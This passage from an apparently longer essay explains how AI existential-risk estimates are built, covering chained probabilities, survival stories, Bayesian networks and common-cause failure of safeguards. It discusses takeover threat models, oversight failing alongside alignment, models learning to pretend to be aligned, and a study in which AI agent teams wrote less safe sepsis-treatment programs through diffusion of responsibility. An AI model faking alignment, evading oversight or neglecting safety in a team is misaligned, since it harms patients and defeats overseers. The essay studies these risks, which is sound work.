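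The participant's own model defines doom as three conditions holding together: people's living conditions are open to dangerous changes, AI is powerful enough to make those changes, and the damage grows faster than society can repair it. This definition covers misaligned systems, misuse and accumulated harm, so it omits fewer routes than a detailed scenario. But the model multiplies the unconditional probabilities of the three conditions. An AI powerful enough to do the damage would probably also outpace the repairs, so the third probability should be conditional on the first two. Using the unconditional probability instead probably understates the risk, as in other step-by-step estimates.

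### Losses with and without a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki use a simpler division that does not assume independence. They count extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as existential outcomes, and ask whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe comes with them. The total is:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

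Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, a 20% chance that it proves permanent, and a 1% chance that people gradually lose power without any catastrophe. The total risk is 2% plus 1%, or 3%. A step-by-step estimate that starts with the catastrophe would leave out the 1%, a third of the total.

Adding the two parts gives an exact total because an outcome can't happen both with and without a catastrophe. But Sienicki and Sienicki note that the mechanisms behind the two parts can interact. For instance, weak institutions might make both a catastrophe and a gradual loss of power more likely. A government that strengthened those institutions could reduce both parts, but someone who studied each part separately might miss this.

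The formula also shows why a single conditional probability is a poor measure of progress. Suppose better emergency services reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 6%, mostly by preventing the ones people would have recovered from. The chance that a catastrophe, if it happens, is permanent might then rise from 20% to 30%, even though the overall chance of a permanent catastrophe has fallen from 2% to 1.8%.

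### Bayesian networks and other risk assessments

A Bayesian network is a diagram of components connected by arrows. Each component has a table giving its probability for every combination of states of the components that point to it. The earlier example is a small network, with arrows from weak institutions to misalignment, power grabs and a failed response. If we learn that AI systems are misaligned, we can reason back along one arrow to infer that weak institutions are more likely, then forward along another to infer that a failed response is more likely too.

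In the white paper *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to decide when an AI system has made cybercrime intolerably dangerous. They prefer networks to fault trees because networks are easier to update when new evidence arrives. Where there is little data, they suggest treating an expert's guess as if it came from a certain number of observations, so that real incidents gradually outweigh it. They apply the method to phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing information such as passwords, but do not propose a definitive threshold.

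An ordinary Bayesian network can't contain a loop of arrows, so it can't directly represent the feedback Kasirzadeh describes. Modellers can get around this by giving each component a copy for each year, with arrows only from earlier copies to later ones. Surveillance in one year can then increase resistance in the next, and so on, but the model becomes much larger.

Other recent methods stay closer to step-by-step estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes scenarios as chains of events leading from an AI capability to a harm. According to Jackson and colleagues' account of a 2026 workshop, modellers estimate how often attacks begin, how likely each one is to succeed and how much damage it does. They start from past attacks, ask experts how much AI changes each figure, and run a simulation that gives a range for the yearly damage. The related *Adapting Probabilistic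 Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) covers a wider range of dangers and reports broad levels of risk. It criticises current assessments for often analysing each pathway separately, and recommends Bayesian networks for pathways that overlap.

None of these methods has produced a probability of existential catastrophe. They are most useful for harms such as cybercrime, where modellers can use past attacks as a starting point.

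### The cost of describing dependence

Modellers often assume independence because describing dependence takes so many numbers. With n yes/no components there are 2ⁿ combinations. Their probabilities must add up to 100%, so a modeller who allows every kind of dependence has to supply 2ⁿ − 1 of them. That is 63 numbers for six components, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Carlsmith needed only six because he wanted the probability of a single combination, in which all six steps come true. A model that includes other routes needs the probabilities of other combinations too.

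Modellers reduce the count by restricting how the components can affect one another. The table gives the numbers needed for ten yes/no components.

| Assumption | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Any dependence is possible | 1,023 |
| Each component depends directly on at most two earlier ones | 35 |
| All dependence comes from one yes/no common cause | 21 |
| All components are independent | 10 |

In a Bayesian network, a component with two arrows pointing to it needs four numbers, and one with five arrows needs 32. A common shortcut reduces the 32 to five by assuming that each cause has its own independent chance of producing the effect. An AND or OR gate needs none, because its inputs fully determine the result, so even a large fault tree can be manageable. The Safety Camp tree uses only nine numbers, four for its divisions and five for the risks, because its worlds must be mutually exclusive.

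Every arrow a modeller leaves out is an assumption about the world, and some of these assumptions matter much more than others. In the example with weak institutions, removing the arrow to power grabs while keeping their average probability at 20% lowers the total risk only from 15.5% to 15.0%. Removing the arrow to a failed response instead lowers it to 12.0%. Either change leaves the modeller with one fewer number to estimate, but the modeller needs at least a rough guess at that number to know whether the arrow can safely be left out.

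## Survival conditions and safeguards that fail together

Carlsmith's chain lists what must happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, so people avoid that catastrophe if any one of its steps fails. Soares suspects that this is backwards, and that it is survival that requires many things to go right. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives an example in which humanity reaches 2070 only if people have at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival and leave a 77.5% risk.

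Soares uses the three figures, which are not his own beliefs, to show that caution about extreme answers can produce a low or a high risk estimate, depending on which outcome the estimator breaks into steps. He thinks shortening the chain does not solve this problem. He would rather people wrote one chain for catastrophe and another for survival, then tried to reconcile them.

### What would have to go right

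Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, gives an even higher estimate of his own, putting the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, and lists about sixteen things that would have to go right to avoid it. Some concern the state of the world. For example, a leading organisation must have time to build AGI safely and a workable plan for using it to stop anyone else from destroying the world with a dangerous one. Others concern the research, where people must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it and do much of the work before there is an AGI to study. The rest concern the organisation, whose managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and whose staff must keep the technology from leaking.

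If sixteen independent conditions each had a 90% chance of holding, all of them would hold only 19% of the time. Soares does not do this multiplication, and he calls the list a toy model. He also accepts that some conditions trade off, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation. The list leaves out misuse, so his 90% covers only misaligned AI.

Lifland, who gave one of the highest estimates among Carlsmith's reviewers, compares the problem to a board game, in which good players look for positions from which they are likely to win instead of only trying not to lose. For AI, such a position might be one in which the main developers have agreed to slow down and have safe systems that can police dangerous ones. Lifland thinks readers should ask whether people will reach a state in which nobody releases a system that could take over, but that Carlsmith's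 steps lead them to ask whether some particular system will do so. Reaching that state is harder than keeping one system from taking over, because it has to hold for every new developer, so very high probabilities for some of Carlsmith's steps may be reasonable even if they feel overconfident.

Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state is important, but replied that a full account of winning would also have to cover misuse, mediocre futures and dangers unrelated to AI, which are outside the scope of his report.

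A LessWrong critique of the report argues that the failure of one of Carlsmith's steps is not enough for a good outcome, which has many requirements of its own. If alignment turns out to be easy, for example, his third step fails and the catastrophe he describes does not happen by that route. But a dictator might still use AI to seize power, or companies that pay a small extra cost for safety might lose out to companies that don't.

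Both lists can be right, because a future can avoid Carlsmith's catastrophe without being good. Someone could consistently give his catastrophe a 5% chance, a good future 22.5%, and dictatorships, other disasters and disappointing futures the remaining 72.5%. The two estimates conflict only if they describe the same event, as they do when Soares's three conditions are taken to be necessary for survival itself.

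### Whether every condition is necessary

Carlsmith replies that the result of Soares's example depends mainly on the probability that survival requires all three conditions. He thinks this requirement is clearly not certain. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem.

The overall chance of survival depends heavily on how likely people are to survive when at least one of the three conditions is missing. Suppose they certainly survive if all three hold, which has a probability of 22.5%. If they never survive otherwise, their overall chance of survival is 22.5%. If they survive half of the time otherwise, it is 61%. Someone who accepted the three conditions' probabilities but put the overall chance at 95% would have to think that people have a 94% chance of surviving even when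 a condition is missing. The disagreement is about this chance of surviving with a condition missing, which multiplying the three probabilities doesn't estimate.

Soares's longer list has the same weakness. One commenter pointed out that it relies on an unstated assumption that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Another defended the assumption by arguing that human intelligence is easy to surpass. In the board game Go, a professional last beat one of the best programs only a year after a computer first beat a professional. This is some evidence that machines can overtake people quickly, though a takeover, unlike Go, would have no fixed rules.

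The LessWrong writer who treated each AGI project as a separate route to catastrophe thinks many of Soares's conditions are reasonable but others are nearly certain to be met. The writer puts the chance that a workable plan for using AGI exists at more than 95%, assuming the other conditions hold. Another condition requires developers to employ people who work on alignment, and the writer thinks they already do. But it also requires that work to be a central part of how companies build AGI, which is harder to judge.

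If six of the sixteen conditions were certain and the other ten stayed at 90%, the chance of all sixteen holding would rise from 19% to 35%. We can therefore infer little about the risk from the number of conditions.

### When dependence lowers the risk

If the figures in Soares's three-condition example are unconditional probabilities, multiplying them assumes that the conditions are independent. If the conditions instead depend on one another as strongly as possible, the other two hold whenever the least likely one does. The probability of survival is then 50%, and the risk falls from 77.5% to 50%.

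Positive dependence lowers the risk here because catastrophe needs only one condition to fail. But meeting one condition could also make another less likely to hold. A long period without accidents, for example, might give researchers more time but also make them complacent. In the extreme case, the three conditions would never all hold together, and the probability of survival would be zero.

Soares accepts that his conditions are positively dependent, since a society able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. He says listing more problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks this chance is small, and cites the American government's ban on private COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic.

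Suppose survival requires all of sixteen conditions to hold. There is a 10% chance that people are very competent, in which case each condition has a 95% chance of holding. Otherwise each has a 70% chance. Each condition then has an average chance of 72.5%, and multiplying that figure by itself for all sixteen gives a 0.6% chance of survival. The correct figure is 4.7%, almost all of it from the competent case. Ignoring the common cause therefore makes survival look about eight times less likely than it is. Correcting for it lowers the risk only from 99.4% to 95.3%, so catastrophe remains very likely on these figures.

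### Common-cause failure

Dependence between safeguards has the opposite effect. If any one of several safeguards could stop a dangerous system, disaster happens only when all of them fail, which is more likely when they share a cause of failure. Engineers call this common-cause failure. For example, a power station may have three backup pumps, but a single flood could disable all three if they are in the same basement.

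Reliability engineers often represent this with a beta factor, written β, which is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause affecting all of them. If there are n safeguards and each fails with probability q, the approximate probability that all fail is:

P(all fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The part before the plus sign is the chance of a shared failure, and the part after it is the chance that every safeguard fails separately.

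Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If only a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three, that cause makes them fail together 1% of the time. Separate failures coincide another 9% × 9% × 9%, or about 0.07%, of the time. The total is about 1.1%, eleven times as high as if all failures were independent.

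| Safeguards, each failing 10% of the time | Independent | A tenth of failures shared | Three-tenths shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

When safeguards share some failures, adding more soon gives almost no extra protection. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, no number of safeguards can bring the risk below 1%. Improving the existing ones may not help much either, unless it reduces the shared failures. With three safeguards, halving the separate failures lowers the risk only from 1.1% to 1.0%, while halving the shared failures lowers it to 0.6%.

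The same arithmetic applies to computer security. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people routinely recommend layers of protection without working out how much each layer adds, and the layers' miss rates multiply only if the layers fail independently. Engineers can estimate β for pumps from records of past breakdowns. No such records exist for safeguards against an AI takeover, so any value of β is a judgement about how the safeguards work.

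### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, divides humanity's defence against AI into four layers, called survival stories because any one of them would be enough for humanity to survive. Scientists may never build extremely powerful AI (a technical plateau), or humanity may ban research towards it (a cultural plateau). If such systems are built, their goals may keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the ones that would (oversight).

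The philosophers consider the next few thousand years. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Loss of political control to AI does not count on its own. They multiply the probabilities that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows the chance that each layer succeeds under some of the views they consider.

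| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving us, that leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. In that case, the total risk is below 5% only if alignment and oversight together have at least a 75% chance of working.

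Like Soares's argument, this one starts from survival, but it needs only one layer to succeed, whereas Soares's example needs every condition to hold. The calculation is a chain estimate of destruction, like Carlsmith's, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets a low risk. Starting from survival mostly affects who has to justify their answers. Someone who is not worried about AI must explain which layer will work, instead of only criticizing a story about disaster.

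### Whether the layers are independent

Cappelen and colleagues say that the obstacles to each story are structurally independent, but they later acknowledge some overlap between the obstacles to alignment and oversight. For example, if AI systems are in conflict with humanity over resources, they will be harder to align and to control. Suppose each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing, considered alone, but oversight always fails when alignment does. The risk is then 12.5%, twice the moderate optimist's 6.25%.

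Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a more specific version of this objection. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Suppose half of oversight's 50% chance of success comes from such methods. Once alignment has failed, oversight has only a 25% chance of working, and the total risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a ban on powerful AI also counts as oversight, and each of three kinds of method contributes equally, oversight has a 17% chance of working once both alignment and the ban have failed, and the total risk is 10.4%.

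These calculations do not change the formula. Cappelen and colleagues already ask for the chance that oversight works given that everything before it has failed, so an estimator who had considered Grossi's point before writing 50% would have no reason to lower that estimate. The objection applies to someone who gives 50% out of ignorance, without noticing that the earlier failures have ruled out some ways to succeed.

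An attempt to strengthen one layer can also weaken another. Grossi imagines that an accident leads people to try to ban powerful AI, and research loses its funding. If someone builds such a system anyway, the methods for controlling it may be out of date. Cappelen and colleagues describe the opposite interaction, in which a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody restricts further development, and ten years later a stronger system destroys humanity. Multiplying fixed success rates for the layers would miss both effects.

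Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that the first layer, a technical plateau, removes the need for the others. A plateau would prevent a sudden takeover by an extremely powerful system, but weaker AI could still cause the accumulated harm that Kasirzadeh describes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that if AI could cause extinction in this way, even over hundreds of years, the situation would not count as a technical plateau. This definition keeps the model consistent but makes a plateau less likely. Someone who gave a plateau a 50% chance while thinking only about superintelligence should now lower that estimate.

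### Missing ways to survive

A list of ways to survive can be incomplete, just as a list of routes to catastrophe can. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take control because the others would stop it. People survive in this world even though no plateau has occurred, alignment has failed, and there is no real human oversight.

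Leaving out a way to survive makes the estimated risk too high, because each one is another layer that would have to fail. Dung therefore treats survival stories as an upper bound on the risk and chains like Carlsmith's as a lower bound, and suggests using both. If someone's lower bound exceeded their upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This is a useful check, but the published figures can't be combined directly, because Carlsmith's event has a deadline of 2070 and includes humanity permanently losing power, which Cappelen and colleagues might not count as destruction.

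Adding a layer for "other survival stories" does not solve the problem. Dung argues that nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they have no concrete idea of. Grossi shows that the result also depends arbitrarily on how many stories the layer contains. Treated as one story with a 50% chance, it halves the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1%, but four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, would reduce the risk to 0.39%.

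Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The friend might stay away for another reason, but that would be surprising. The comparison is too favourable to their method, because people know from long experience why friends miss parties, but nobody has experience of surviving extremely powerful AI.

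### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

The oversight and alignment layers consist of several techniques, and AI companies often say that they rely on a combination of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far such techniques would fail in the same circumstances. In its example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if they always fail together. If a tenth of each technique's failures were shared by all ten, the chance of all ten failing together would be about 1% by the beta-factor formula.

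Dung and Mai compare seven techniques with seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are compatible with the way companies now train AI and cost relatively little. One rewards a model for answers that people prefer, another uses an AI's judgements instead, and the third trains a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to five of the seven conditions:

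- AI abilities advance very far or in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Narrow training on one bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models apply what they learned in training dangerously in new situations.

Using all three techniques together may therefore add much less protection than one would expect from three safeguards. Other combinations look better, such as debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, while representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's comparison, these two techniques share only one weakness, which is that models may behave differently in new situations. Six of the seven techniques have that weakness.

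Adding a weaker safeguard can reduce risk more than adding a stronger one if its failures coincide less often with those of the existing safeguard. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. A second one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, lowers the joint risk to 5%. One that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, lowers it to 2%. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prioritize techniques that fail differently from the rest, even if they are less reliable.

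Their comparison does not provide a value for β. They count a condition as a weakness if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques that share a weakness will not necessarily fail together. They also describe the analysis as exploratory, and they reached their judgements by argument, not experiment. The comparison gives a reason to distrust any estimate that simply multiplies the techniques' failure rates, but it does not show how much higher the estimate should be.

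### Agents that check less in a team

Even safeguards with no weakness in common can undermine one another if the people running each one rely on the others to catch mistakes. Suppose one inspector alone misses 10% of faults, but two inspectors might each miss 40% because each is careless when the other is there. Even if their mistakes were independent, 16% of faults would get past both, so two inspectors would be worse than one. The beta-factor formula can't represent this, because it assumes that adding a safeguard leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged.

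Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening illness. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so each one showed how the agents that wrote it had weighed safety against money. In some runs a single agent did the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same AI model.

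The teams made less safe choices. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave, and more capable models were not consistently better.

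Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They had another AI read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 when the researchers compared runs that were similar in these behaviours. In the recommender task, differences in these behaviours clearly explained the gap for only one model.

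Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program worked better. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points across the models, compared with an ordinary team. A written safety specification raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program. It seems to have worked by making their individual decisions more cautious.

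These were small programming tasks designed to make safety and cost conflict, and all five models came from Anthropic, so the size of the effect can't be used to estimate the chance that safeguards would fail in a catastrophe. But the result is evidence against treating each extra agent as an independent chance to catch a mistake.
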